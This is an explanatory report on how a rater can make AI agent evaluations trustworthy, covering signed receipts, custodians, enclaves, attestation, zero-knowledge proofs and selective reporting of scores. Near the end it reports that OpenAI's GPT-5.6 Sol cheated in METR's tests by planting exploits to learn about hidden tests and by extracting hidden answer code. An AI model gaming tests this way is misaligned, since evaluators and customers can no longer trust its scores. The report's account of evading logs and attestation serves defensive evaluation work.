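1. The owner's public encryption key goes into the agent's authorisation token, the digital pass that the agent shows to services. The token's issuer signs it, so nobody can swap in a different key unnoticed.
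2. The agent asks the payment company for a refund and presents the token. The company checks the issuer's signature, then pays or refuses.
3. The company writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the response.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key, signs it with its own key and submits it to a public transparency log, which returns an inclusion proof.
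5. Later the owner hashes the token and asks the log for every receipt filed under that hash. For each one, the owner checks the inclusion proof and the company's signature, then decrypts the contents.

The agent and its harness never hold the company's signing key, so they can't forge a receipt. If someone steals the key, the company can revoke it. Sello then rejects any receipt that entered the log after the revocation, even if the receipt carries an earlier date.

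Receipts need little computing time or storage. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took about 0.28. Each receipt takes 467 bytes, whatever the size of the request, and an owner could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds of computing time. These figures come from a simulated log on the same machine, so they leave out the network delay of a real one, but a service can avoid making the agent wait by answering first and filing the receipt afterwards.

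A receipt contains only hashes of the request and the response, so someone must keep the originals for the rater to learn how much the company paid. If a retailer loses a request that reflects badly on it, the rater can prove that a call took place but can't determine the amount.

Sello was also designed for owners who distrust their agent or the company running it. In the refund test, the owner is the retailer being rated, which could decline to decrypt an embarrassing receipt. The rater should therefore issue the test's tokens with its own encryption key in them. Even then, the retailer could give the agent a second token, and the rater wouldn't know to look for receipts filed under it. *Notarized Agents* suggests encrypting receipts to a regulator as well as the owner, but nobody has built that version.

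The public log used in the reference design may not support searches by token without extra infrastructure. A dishonest service can also issue two receipts for one event, so owners treat receipts as duplicates if every detail matches, including the time to the second. Two real refunds for one kettle in the same second would therefore count as one, unless the responses differed, for instance in a transaction number.

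The biggest obstacle is adoption, which the paper puts at zero in 2026. It concedes that services have no reason to start issuing these receipts. The paper compares Sello with seven other receipt systems and finds that none of them has the receiving service sign. That finding seems too strong for one of them, Signet, since the paper describes a version in which the server signs its responses with its own key. In most of the others, the agent or a gateway under the operator's control signs the receipt, so the receipt doesn't add an independent witness.

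A rater can get much of the benefit today by asking the payment company for its transaction list. The list isn't in a public log, and the company could change it later, but it shows amounts instead of hashes and already exists for accounting.

### Records that the operator writes and a custodian holds

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). The group is standardising how a company can register signed statements with an independent service and get a receipt. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes applying this to AI agents. It is an individual draft, not an adopted standard, and expires on 15 October 2026.

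Under the draft, the retailer would sign one record for each important action, such as a payment or a credit decision. A custodian with no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour would hold the records. The custodian would accept a record only if it links by hash to the previous record, its sequence number is correct and the retailer captured it within the past five minutes, according to the retailer's own clock. The custodian would then issue a signed receipt. Anyone could later check a record without the retailer's help.

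This arrangement preserves the record early and outside the retailer's control, but the retailer still writes everything in it. According to the draft, a missing sequence number would reveal a suppressed record even if an attacker controlled the software that captures actions. As with any numbered log, this works only if the record was numbered before it disappeared. The draft also allows the custodian to assign numbers on arrival, in which case a record that never arrived would leave no gap. For a rating, the custodian therefore serves the same purpose as a frequent checkpoint, and the rater still needs an account of the refunds from another source.

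### The model provider's copy and taps on the network

If the refund agent uses a model over the internet, the model's provider may already hold a copy of every request and reply. Dai and colleagues retrieved OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 model calls in their GPT-5.5 runs. Each copy matched the researchers' ledger exactly, and the two checks reached the same findings from either source. The ledger is only as trustworthy as the people running the sandbox, but they can't alter the provider's copy.

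The provider returned only 72% and 74% of the calls for the two harnesses added later, which receive replies piece by piece as the model writes them. A provider's copy also records only what passes to and from the model, so it wouldn't have exposed the false test results that the harness passed on. And the copy isn't independent when the provider is the rated party, as OpenAI would be if a rater were grading its own agent.

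For tests inside a developer's own data centre, Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes network taps, devices that copy the traffic passing through a cable. The working draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. It addresses how rival states could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI, a much harder problem than handling refunds.

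The taps capture what the monitored hardware computes but send the verifier only signed hashes, while the data centre's owner keeps the unhashed data. Later the verifier picks random samples, and the owner must enter the matching data into a sealed computer that re-runs the work and releases only the information both sides agreed on. Several devices from different suppliers compute the same hashes, so the design doesn't rely on any single chip, but it does need guards, sensors and inspections to stop anyone from rewiring the taps.

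Random sampling is good at catching repeated violations. If the verifier checks 1% of all workloads, a developer that breaks the rules 300 times has about a 95% chance of being caught at least once, while a developer that breaks them once has a 1% chance. The method therefore suits a claim like "this data centre never runs unapproved models on a large scale" far better than one like "every refund over £100 had a manager's approval".

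Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but the system is still only a design. The draft also says that both sides must agree beforehand how to investigate a mismatch. Every method in this section needs such an agreement, because a hardware fault or a bug in the checking software can cause a mismatch as easily as cheating can.

| Second record | What it covers | What it leaves out | Who must be trusted |
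|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger at the model and environment boundaries | Model requests and replies, processes, file changes | Events at outside companies, the text of the last tool output | Whoever runs the sandbox |
| Gateway log | Every action sent through it, including refused ones | Actions by another route, what the recipient did | Whoever runs the gateway |
| Service's own transaction list | Payments made, with amounts | Attempts that never reached the service | The service |
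| Service-signed receipts (Sello) | Calls received and their results, mostly as hashes | Services that issue none, tokens the rater doesn't know about | The service, plus the log's operator for a full search |
| Operator's records held by a custodian (SCITT draft) | Whatever the operator submits | Whatever it doesn't submit | The operator for the content, the custodian for safekeeping |
| Model provider's copy | Calls to that provider's models | False tool results, other providers, calls not stored | The provider |
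| Network taps | Work done on the monitored hardware | Hidden hardware, events outside the data centre | The guards and inspectors, but no single device |

Two records that are available now provide most of the evidence needed to grade the refund test. A ledger in a sandbox run by the rater shows what the model asked for and received, and the payment company's list shows what the company paid.

### One operator behind both records

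A second record adds nothing if the same people can edit both. This is the main weakness of a ledger or gateway that the retailer installs for itself. Dai and colleagues assume an honest sandbox operator, which would be hard to defend in that case. They used separate database passwords to keep the harness from writing ledger entries, but these don't stop an administrator who controls the whole machine.

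During a test, the rater can solve this by running the sandbox. The retailer then has to trust the rater, which could alter the ledger to justify a bad grade. Cankaya gives the monitored party a copy of everything that leaves the taps. Similarly, if the retailer receives each ledger checkpoint as the test runs, either side can prove it if the other rewrites the ledger.

After launch, the agent runs on the retailer's own systems, so the rater has to rely on outsiders such as the payment company, the model provider or a custodian. These outsiders may help the retailer cheat. Emirdag calls collusion "the fundamental limitation of any two-party evidence system", because an operator and a custodian who cooperate can invent or suppress records without anyone who relies on their receipts finding out. *Notarized Agents* offers only a partial answer, which is that most real actions leave traces with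 several parties, so all of them would have to agree on a false account.

To hide a £400 refund, for example, the retailer would need help from the payment company, the customer's bank and perhaps the customer. None of them gains much from the retailer's grade, and a payment company that falsified its books would risk far more than one client's business. Collusion is more plausible between companies that share an owner, or between a custodian and the client paying its fees. A rater therefore gains more from a second record kept by an organisation with no ties to the first record-keeper than from additional records kept by that record-keeper's business partners.

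### Private data and empty archives

A second record also duplicates whatever data the agent handled. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log can contain the full task, the model's reasoning, personal data and details of access tokens, which makes it a valuable target for thieves. A refund agent's log would include customers' names, addresses and complaints. This hardly matters in a test, where the rater can invent the customers, but it becomes serious once the agent deals with real ones.

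Encryption solves part of the problem. The recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypts entries by default and can reveal them one at a time, so an auditor investigating one refund needn't see the others. But the labels on encrypted records still reveal some information. Sello's public log shows which company signed each receipt and which receipts belong to the same token. In the SCITT draft, the visible part of each record shows the agent, time and sequence number, which a competitor with access could use to work out how many refunds a retailer makes in a day.

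Emirdag also has the retailer replace each sensitive field with a hash of its value before signing, so that an authorised person can check the value later. The draft specifies a plain SHA-256 hash, so someone could recover a short value such as a phone number by guessing. Hashing each value together with a long random number, as in a commitment, would prevent this.

An append-only record doesn't allow deletion, which is a problem if a customer has a legal right to have personal data erased. The draft leaves this problem to whoever runs the service. The retailer could encrypt each customer's entries under a separate key and compute the hash chain over the encrypted text. Destroying every copy of a customer's key would then make that customer's entries unreadable without breaking the chain. The entries could no longer be used as evidence, so the rater should first finish any check that depends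 on them.

Some business customers require a model provider to keep no prompts or replies, which leaves no copy to compare with the ledger. The rater could ask for an exception covering the test account, which should be easy to grant when the test uses invented customers. For live use, the provider could return a signed hash of each request and reply and keep nothing, while the retailer stored the text. The retailer couldn't then change a stored reply unnoticed, but it could still delete both the reply and the hash, so the provider would also have to number the calls and report the total.

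## Proving which model and which test produced a score

The payment company's list and a ledger kept outside the harness can prove what the refund agent did during a test, but not which software did it. A retailer could take the test with an expensive model and then serve customers with a cheaper one. A rater could also publish one set of tasks and run an easier one.

Publishing hashes isn't enough to prevent this, because the retailer can publish the hash of one model's weights (the numbers set during training) and then run a different model. Something has to tie the hash to the computation. Special hardware can do this by signing a statement about the software it loaded, and a zero-knowledge proof can do it with mathematics alone.

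### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is an isolated part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory and keeps the keys where no software can reach them. Early TEEs protected single programs and had little memory. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that newer TEEs protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so developers can run ordinary software inside.

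A TEE can also prove to someone far away what it has loaded, which is called remote attestation. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, also known as RFC 9334, names three roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party acts on the verifier's result. In the refund test, the attester is the machine that runs the agent, the verifier is the rater's checking software, and the relying party might be an insurer that prices a policy on the grade. One exchange goes like this:

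1. The machine starts up. Before each layer of software runs, the layer beneath it hashes it and adds the hash to a protected register. As in a hash chain, the final value depends on every layer and on their order.
2. The verifier sends a fresh random number as a challenge.
3. The chip signs the register's value together with the challenge, using a private key that never leaves the hardware. The manufacturer has certified the matching public key.
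4. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the challenge. It then compares the register's value with a published reference value, which is what the approved software would produce.
5. The verifier passes its result to the relying party.

The reference value is of little use unless people know which source code it corresponds to. Ideally, anyone could build the software from public code and get the same hash. Gloria Z notes that such reproducible builds are not yet the norm, and that many projects instead rely on a trusted build service to attest to which source code produced the hash.

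The challenge in step 2 stops the retailer from reusing an old attestation only if the verifier checks the challenge. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, reports a trial with an open-source verifier and a software imitation of a security chip. The verifier accepted the approved software and rejected both a machine with different software and a statement in which one signed byte had changed. Sokolov did not test a replayed attestation, because the verifier's unmodified scheme never compared the challenge. With such a verifier, a retailer could save a genuine attestation in March, change the agent, and present the old attestation in November. The draft's latest version requires verifiers to reject evidence with a missing or wrong challenge whenever anyone relies on it to show that two pieces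 of evidence date from the same period.

### Loaded software and later behaviour

A successful attestation shows what the machine loaded, not what it did afterwards. *On the Relationship Between Remote Attestation and Behavioral Evidence Recording* (Kamimura, 2026), another individual IETF draft, focuses on this distinction. An intruder can compromise a system a second after it passes attestation. The system can also leave events out of its log, or record them wrongly because of a bug. And unless someone designs a way to link each log entry to a particular attestation, an operator could present a valid attestation from one machine with a log from another.

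Sokolov's draft proposes linking each action record to the platform's attestation by including a hash of the attestation in the record and having both answer the same challenge. The rater would then know that the record came from a machine in a known state. The record would still be a self-report, as the draft acknowledges, because nobody has independently observed the action.

The separation is less sharp when the attested software includes the harness. If the rater has read the harness's code, the retailer can't have swapped in a version that writes £40 when the agent requests £400. This removes one of the main ways to falsify a log as it is written, but the log can still be wrong because of unintentional defects in the harness. SWE-agent, for example, leaves some tool calls out of its saved records, and an attested copy would omit them too.

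A TEE can also improve evidence from outside. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes trusted programs that fetch data from a named source and can show that it came from there. Attested software could download the transaction list directly from the payment company, so the rater wouldn't have to rely on the retailer's copy, but the software could not show that the list is correct.

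All of this assumes that the measurement covers everything that affects behaviour. Gloria Z thinks gaps in that coverage are perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail, and cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits. Configuration settings and start-up options can change what a program does without changing the program. For the refund agent, these would include the standing instructions, the refund limit, the logging settings and any moderation filter. If the measurement leaves out the refund limit, the retailer can run the test with a £100 limit, raise it to £1,000 afterwards and still present the same measurement.

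### A benchmark inside an enclave

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies attestation to a complete test. It addresses the case where the developer won't share its weights with the auditor and the auditor won't share its test questions with the developer. Both send their secrets to an enclave that neither controls.

The protocol has an optional stage for quantising the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. The developer may need to do this because enclaves often have little memory. An enclave quantises the model and attests that the smaller model came from the full one, identifying each by its hash.

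The audit itself follows these steps:

1. The enclave starts from a public software image, creates an encryption key pair, and attests to both the image and the public key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then encrypts the model to that key, and the auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
3. The enclave decrypts and hashes everything, then runs the test in a sandbox, so that malicious code in the model or the test can't interfere with the measurements.
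4. It releases one aggregated result and an attestation that binds this result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The attestation goes into a transparency log.

In the last stage, which serves the customer, a new enclave fetches the audit's attestation, loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the audited model's. The customer sends an encrypted prompt and gets back a reply with an attestation that covers the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result. If the reply is harmful, the customer can show a regulator which audited model produced it. Linking the deployed model to its audit also catches honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

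Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves using a 4-bit quantised version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. They ran 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarisation and toxic content. They compared the enclave with ordinary processors and with a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models.

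| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on the knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores at the enclave's hourly price | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, model at 16 bits | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The paper's headline cost, 21.7 times that of a GPU, is for an ordinary four-core processor without an enclave. In the same table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the speed difference between the enclave and the GPU comes from the processor, since the enclave ran only about 10% slower than the same four cores without it. The enclave cost more than those cores alone mainly because Amazon's enclaves need a larger rented machine.

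If the refund agent writes 5,000 tokens for each of its 200 tasks, or a million in total, the test would take over six days in the enclave and about 80 minutes on the GPU at these speeds. It would cost $58 in the enclave and $1.20 on the GPU. The enclave is therefore affordable for a one-off test, but not for running every customer conversation.

With 500 questions, the accuracy figures have a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the first three rows don't differ reliably. The GPU's advantage is probably too large to be chance, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute it to the higher precision and a different context size. This gap matters for the preparation stage, where they suggest that a developer could audit the small model and deploy the full one, treating the audit as a valid approximation. But the attestation proves only that one model came from the other, and here the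 two set-ups differed by 7.5 points. A rater should name the version it tested and grade the full model separately.

### What enclaves cost on current GPUs

The measurement of the prototype's slowness is already out of date. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version on GPUs with confidential computing, which means running software in TEEs, might reduce the overhead to about five times. They also wrote that the technology could not yet combine several GPUs, which large models need.

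*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, June 2026) reports measurements from a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The hardware encrypted traffic between the GPUs and between the GPUs and the main processor. Each comparison used the same machine, disks and model files, with protection on or off.

| Work on the protected server | Loss of speed |
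|---|---|
| Answering prompts on one GPU, with tuned software | under 1% |
| Answering prompts on four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| Answering prompts on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

The model that answered prompts on four and eight GPUs has 229 billion parameters, nearly 30 times as many as the one in the Nitro prototype. With unmodified software, it often lost 30% to 40% of its speed. The GPU's own arithmetic hardly slows down. Part of the slowdown occurs because the main processor must send each command to the GPU through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds, and generating one token can take many commands. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the software bundled all the commands into one, the slowdown fell to 4%. The rest comes from encrypting the data the GPUs send each other,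 which accounts for the entire slowdown in training.

Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, so they probably have an interest in reporting a small performance loss. They report that NVIDIA has found similar losses, but NVIDIA sells the chips. Still, they describe their method in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, and they published the unflattering results for untuned software and training. The study covers a single server, so it doesn't show how much protection slows a model that spans several. It also excludes the time for attestation and start-up and doesn't test whether the protection works.

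If the 3% loss holds more generally, an 80-minute refund test would take two or three minutes longer. The slowdown would then no longer be a serious argument against running tests in enclaves, at least for models that fit on one server.

### Audits among several parties with secrets

Real tests often involve more than two parties. For the refund agent, a model developer may hold the weights, the retailer the harness and its instructions, and the rater the private tasks. Earlier systems needed a custom protocol for each arrangement. *Cove*, a framework presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, lets the parties assemble an audit from reusable attested steps, with each computation building on earlier ones.

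*Cove* can express three kinds of audit. The simplest attaches evidence of a model's tested capabilities to its replies. The second is a confidential benchmark like the one in *Attestable Audits*, and the third lets two parties verify each other's capabilities. Its designers have published an implementation on Intel's TEE technology and demonstrated the benchmark from start to finish. One of the three uses therefore has a working prototype, which is further than most proposals in this area have got.

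Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic inspected the same code and then ran it on private data from more than one of them. It argues for this approach on the grounds that every party can check code down to the last byte, but nobody can check a human inspector that way.

An enclave protects only what runs inside it. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes auditing private material with an AI auditor and TEEs, but the design still relies on outside model services. The paper expects developers to offer confidential versions of their models soon. Until they do, the provider of the auditor's model sees whatever the auditor sends it.

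### Is the rated model the one that answers customers?

The same boundary is also a problem for ratings after launch, because most retailers rent a model over the internet instead of running one themselves. Even if a retailer put its harness in an enclave and attested to it perfectly, the attestation would end at the request to the model provider, and only the provider can attest to the model.

*Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four providers it examined (Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI) offered attestation through its model interface as of September. Google and Amazon sell enclaves to cloud customers but don't extend them to the models they host, and Anthropic and OpenAI document no such service. The paper estimates that providers could meet a legal requirement within two or three years by adapting existing infrastructure. Given the GPU measurements, that seems achievable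 for models on a single server. Confidential AI services already exist as privacy products, and Gloria Z describes designs from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the start-up Tinfoil.

Updates are a harder problem. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), which proposed a similar two-stage check before the prototype existed, points out that deployed models may change more often than anyone audits them. Any edit changes the hash, whether it is trivial or dangerous, so the rating no longer applies even if the retailer only corrects a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions. The rater could let the retailer alter listed parts of the configuration freely, but changes to those parts could also affect the agent's behaviour. Repeating the automated tests for each new version is safer, and enclaves make this easier because nobody has to exchange secrets again.

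An attestation also covers only the machine that produced it. The retailer could run one attested agent for inspectors and ten unattested ones for customers. The rating therefore has to apply to individual replies or transactions that carry a valid attestation. The customer's app has to reject those that don't, because hardly any customer would check by hand.

### What a rater has to trust

An attestation can be trusted only if the manufacturer has kept control of the chip's keys. Gloria Z explains that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can in principle sign a valid statement about any software without owning the chip. Outsiders can't inspect how Intel, AMD or NVIDIA generate these keys and fix them in the hardware, and they can't fully inspect the chip designs. Gloria Z considers this lack of auditability the biggest problem with TEEs. Some commercial products use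 security chips with open designs, but the manufacturing remains opaque.

Amazon designs the hardware for Nitro Enclaves and runs the data centre. That's fine for grading a retailer's refund agent and much less so for grading one of Amazon's own models. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several makers' TEEs so that each reader can choose which attestation to believe. But each added TEE is another place where the weights or questions could leak, and breaking one is enough to expose them.

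Side channels are a second weakness. A program's timing, power use or pattern of memory access can reveal secrets even when the memory is encrypted, and researchers have found many of these leaks over the past decade. Manufacturers can fix many of them with updates, though some fixes slow the chip down. If the signing key leaks, someone can forge a grade, whereas if the test questions leak, the rater needs new ones before the next test but the grade it has just issued still stands.

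Physical attacks can expose that key. BadRAM, presented in May 2025, broke AMD's protection by making a memory module misreport its size to the processor. AMD responded with a firmware update. In October 2025 another group published TEE.fail, which used inexpensive equipment to observe the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The group recovered signing keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines, and showed that this also undermines attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs when they depend on those processors. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind.

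That reply is reasonable for these companies' intended customers, who rent a machine in a guarded data centre and worry mostly about other tenants and rogue administrators. It is less reassuring for ratings, because a developer that tests a model on its own servers has the access, time and motive to tamper with them. The rater can reduce this risk by requiring the test to run in the data centre of a company with no stake in the grade. It should also reject attestations from chips with known unpatched flaws, which it can identify from the firmware version in the signed statement.

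### The argument over TEEs in AI governance

Most of the 2026 discussion is about whether governments could use TEEs to enforce limits on AI, a more ambitious goal than ratings. Gloria Z, writing during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a good case for both sides.

One argument for attestation is that it could help prevent misuse without anyone reading users' conversations. Attested software could apply safety filters and write audit logs while keeping the conversations private, and outsiders could confirm that it does. Companies also have a commercial reason to build the technology, since customers want privacy, so regulators could add checks to existing infrastructure instead of forcing firms to start from scratch.

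A state that wanted to cheat on a treaty would have physical access to its own chips and might have influence over a chip maker. A machine can also run a second, undeclared virtual machine next to the attested one. Gloria Z calculates that a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could reach a proposed treaty's strict training limit in about 100 days by diverting 1% of its computing power in this way. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that trusted output from one chip may give an auditor too little information about work spread across many chips. The technology raises a political objection too, because hardware that lets a buyer refuse an unaudited model would also let a government refuse software it dislikes.

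Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, distinguishes between commercial cheats, well-resourced groups and states as adversaries, and argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, instead of impossible. By that measure, ratings are one of the easier uses. A rating covers one named system, so the rater needn't account for every chip in the building. A retailer that wants a better grade is also a far weaker opponent than a state. Of the objections to using such hardware to verify treaties, those about physical access and trust in the manufacturer also apply to ratings. The rater can reduce the problem of physical access by choosing where the test runs.

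### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted chip. It lets a developer convince anyone that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs, in this case the model's weights. South and colleagues first demonstrated this for evaluations of real-world models in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zk-SNARKs* (2024). A zk-SNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. The method has four steps.

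The developer first publishes c = H(r ‖ W), a commitment to the weights W, where r is random. It should do this before seeing the test questions, since otherwise it could train the model on them before committing.

Next, the developer writes the model's computation as a circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications on whole numbers. For a model with two secret weights, 3 and 5, and the inputs 2 and 1, the circuit has two multiplications (3 × 2 = 6 and 5 × 1 = 5) and one addition (6 + 5 = 11). Real models also contain other operations, which the circuit handles with approximations or lookup tables, and fractions, which it rounds to a fixed precision. The proof therefore covers a slightly altered version of the model.

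For each test question x, the developer runs the model, publishes the output y and attaches a proof of this statement:

there exist W and r such that c = H(r ‖ W) and y = model(W, x).

Anyone can check the proof against c, x and y. In the small example, it would show that the committed weights turn the inputs 2 and 1 into 11, without revealing that the weights are 3 and 5. The proof doesn't hide what people can learn about the weights from the outputs. If the developer also released the output for the inputs 1 and 0, it would be 3, which is the first weight. Real models have far too many weights for this to work so easily, but their outputs can still reveal some information about the weights.

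Finally, the checker calculates the score, which is the number of questions for which the output y(i) equals the right answer a(i), divided by the total number of questions n. Since every output has a proof, anyone can calculate the score. If the outputs must stay secret, the developer can add a proof that the score was calculated correctly. South and colleagues package the proofs into a single attestation that a model with fixed, private weights achieved a stated score on public questions. A customer could later ask for a proof that a reply came from weights with the same commitment.

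The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to make the proofs. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs almost 17 million multiplications for each token, and an 8-billion-parameter model needs around 8 billion. The developer has to prove that all of them are correct, although newer methods have shortcuts for large blocks of multiplications. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave was about a hundred times slower than a GPU, and they describe the approach of South and colleagues as orders of magnitude slower still.

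Later systems can handle much larger models. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving a full inference by a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes a reply, proving the 500 prompts of one benchmark in the Nitro prototype would take about five days, and proving the refund test, with five replies for each of 200 tasks, would take about ten. Extra machines could share that work, and newer methods have probably reduced it, but the flagship models that most ratings cover likely have far more than 13 billion parameters.

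A zero-knowledge proof can show that an agent's model produced a given reply to a given prompt, but the proof is just as valid if the harness put a false tool output in the prompt. It therefore doesn't replace a second record of what the tools returned.

### Choosing between a TEE, a proof and a second test

The oldest way to check a score is to run the test again. This needs no special technology if the rater can get the model's weights, and a sample of the tasks can be enough. Suppose a retailer has relabelled the refund agent's 16 failures as successes. A rater that re-runs 20 of the 200 tasks at random has about an 83% chance of picking at least one relabelled task.

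An agent may behave differently when the rater re-runs a task, so one mismatch could be luck. The rater would have to repeat the suspicious tasks several times before accusing anyone. Re-running them over a vendor's interface also leaves the rater unable to confirm which model is being tested, because the vendor decides which model answers.

| | TEE | Zero-knowledge proof | Re-running the test |
|---|---|---|---|
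| Who must be trusted | The chip maker, whoever can touch the machine, and the reviewers of the loaded code | Nobody for the model's computation, if the cryptography and proof software are sound | The rater, and the vendor if it hosts the model |
| Cost | About 1% to 3% extra on a tuned GPU server, or 48 times a GPU in the 2025 prototype | Orders of magnitude more than running the model | A second full test, or a share of one |
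| Secrecy of the weights | Hidden from the rater unless the TEE leaks | Hidden, apart from what the outputs reveal | None from the rater, unless the vendor hosts the model |
| Secrecy of the questions | Hidden from the developer unless the TEE leaks | None from the developer, which must run the model on them | Hidden only if the rater runs the model itself |

For an open-weight model, re-running is the obvious choice, since anyone who doubts the score can repeat the test. Zero-knowledge proofs suit small models when the stakes are high and the test questions are public, such as a credit-scoring model that a bank won't disclose. When a large model and its test are both private, only a TEE keeps both secret at an acceptable cost. A rater that doesn't fully trust the chip maker can repeat a random sample of the tasks in a TEE from a different manufacturer, so that a forger would have to defeat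 both TEEs.

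## What an authentic record does not establish

A record is authentic if it is what its publisher says it is. For the refund agent, this means that the stated model and harness were run on the stated 200 tasks, and that nobody has altered the results. A rating is valid if its conclusion follows from the record. Hashes, outside witnesses and enclaves protect authenticity, but a developer that uses all of them can still publish a misleading grade based on an authentic record.

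### The best of ten runs

Suppose a model would answer 50% of a very large pool of questions correctly. Its developer runs ten attested evaluations, each on a fresh random draw of 500 questions, and publishes the best. The standard error, which measures how far a single run's score typically falls from the true one, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.0224, or 2.24 percentage points.

The scores follow roughly a bell curve around 50%. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies about 1.54 standard errors above the middle on average, so the developer can expect to publish

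50 + 1.54 × 2.24 ≈ 53.4%.

| Runs | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 51.3% |
| 10 | 53.4% |
| 100 | 55.6% |

The usual error bars don't account for reporting only the best of several runs. The 95% confidence interval from a single run lies entirely above the true score about 2.5% of the time. For the best of ten runs, the chance rises to about 22% (1 − 0.975<sup>10</sup>).

If a developer runs an evaluation ten times and publishes only the best score, all ten attestations are still valid. Each ties one score to one model and one set of questions, but a customer who sees only the published one can't tell that the other nine exist. A team can produce the same kind of bias without intending to deceive anyone, by repeating a test whenever a bad score looks like a glitch but never repeating a good one.

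The remedy is for the developer to register every run in a public log before it starts, recording a run number, the scoring rule, and the hashes of the model, harness and questions. Afterwards the developer adds the score, or the reason the run stopped. Leading medical journals have required advance registration of clinical trials since 2005, for much the same reason. An enclave could enforce registration by requiring an inclusion proof from the log before it starts a test.

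If the developer has to publish all ten scores, the repetition becomes useful because averaging them reduces the standard error from 2.24 points to 2.24 / √10, or about 0.71 points.

Registration does not stop a developer from abandoning a run that starts badly, so the rater should decide beforehand how to count unfinished runs. A developer that has the questions could also rehearse on an unregistered machine and register only the configuration that did best. The rater can prevent this by keeping the questions private, because nobody can then run the official test without the rater, who can count the runs. Ordinary development takes many practice runs, which need not be registered if they use different questions.

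### Three scores from the same runs

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results, depending on how it scored cheating. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. METR uses the model's success rates to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs.

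METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

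| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. The longest tasks take a person about a day, so the two higher values are extrapolations. Excluding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

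Better protection of the log would not have narrowed this range, because the disagreement is about what the score should mean. A customer who wants work done within the rules should count cheating as failure, though this may understate what the model could do, since it might have been able to solve the same tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success can overstate the model's ability, because finding a hidden answer is a different skill from writing the program. For a buyer, 11.3 hours seems the most useful headline figure, provided the other two values appear beside it. METR relied partly on other evidence, including benchmark results from OpenAI, to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

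The refund test could raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the agent paid the right refund but skipped a required identity check in ten of its 184 successes. Its score is 92% if those ten count as successes and 87% if they don't. The registration should therefore include the scoring rule, so that the retailer can't choose it after seeing the results.

### When the test itself is wrong

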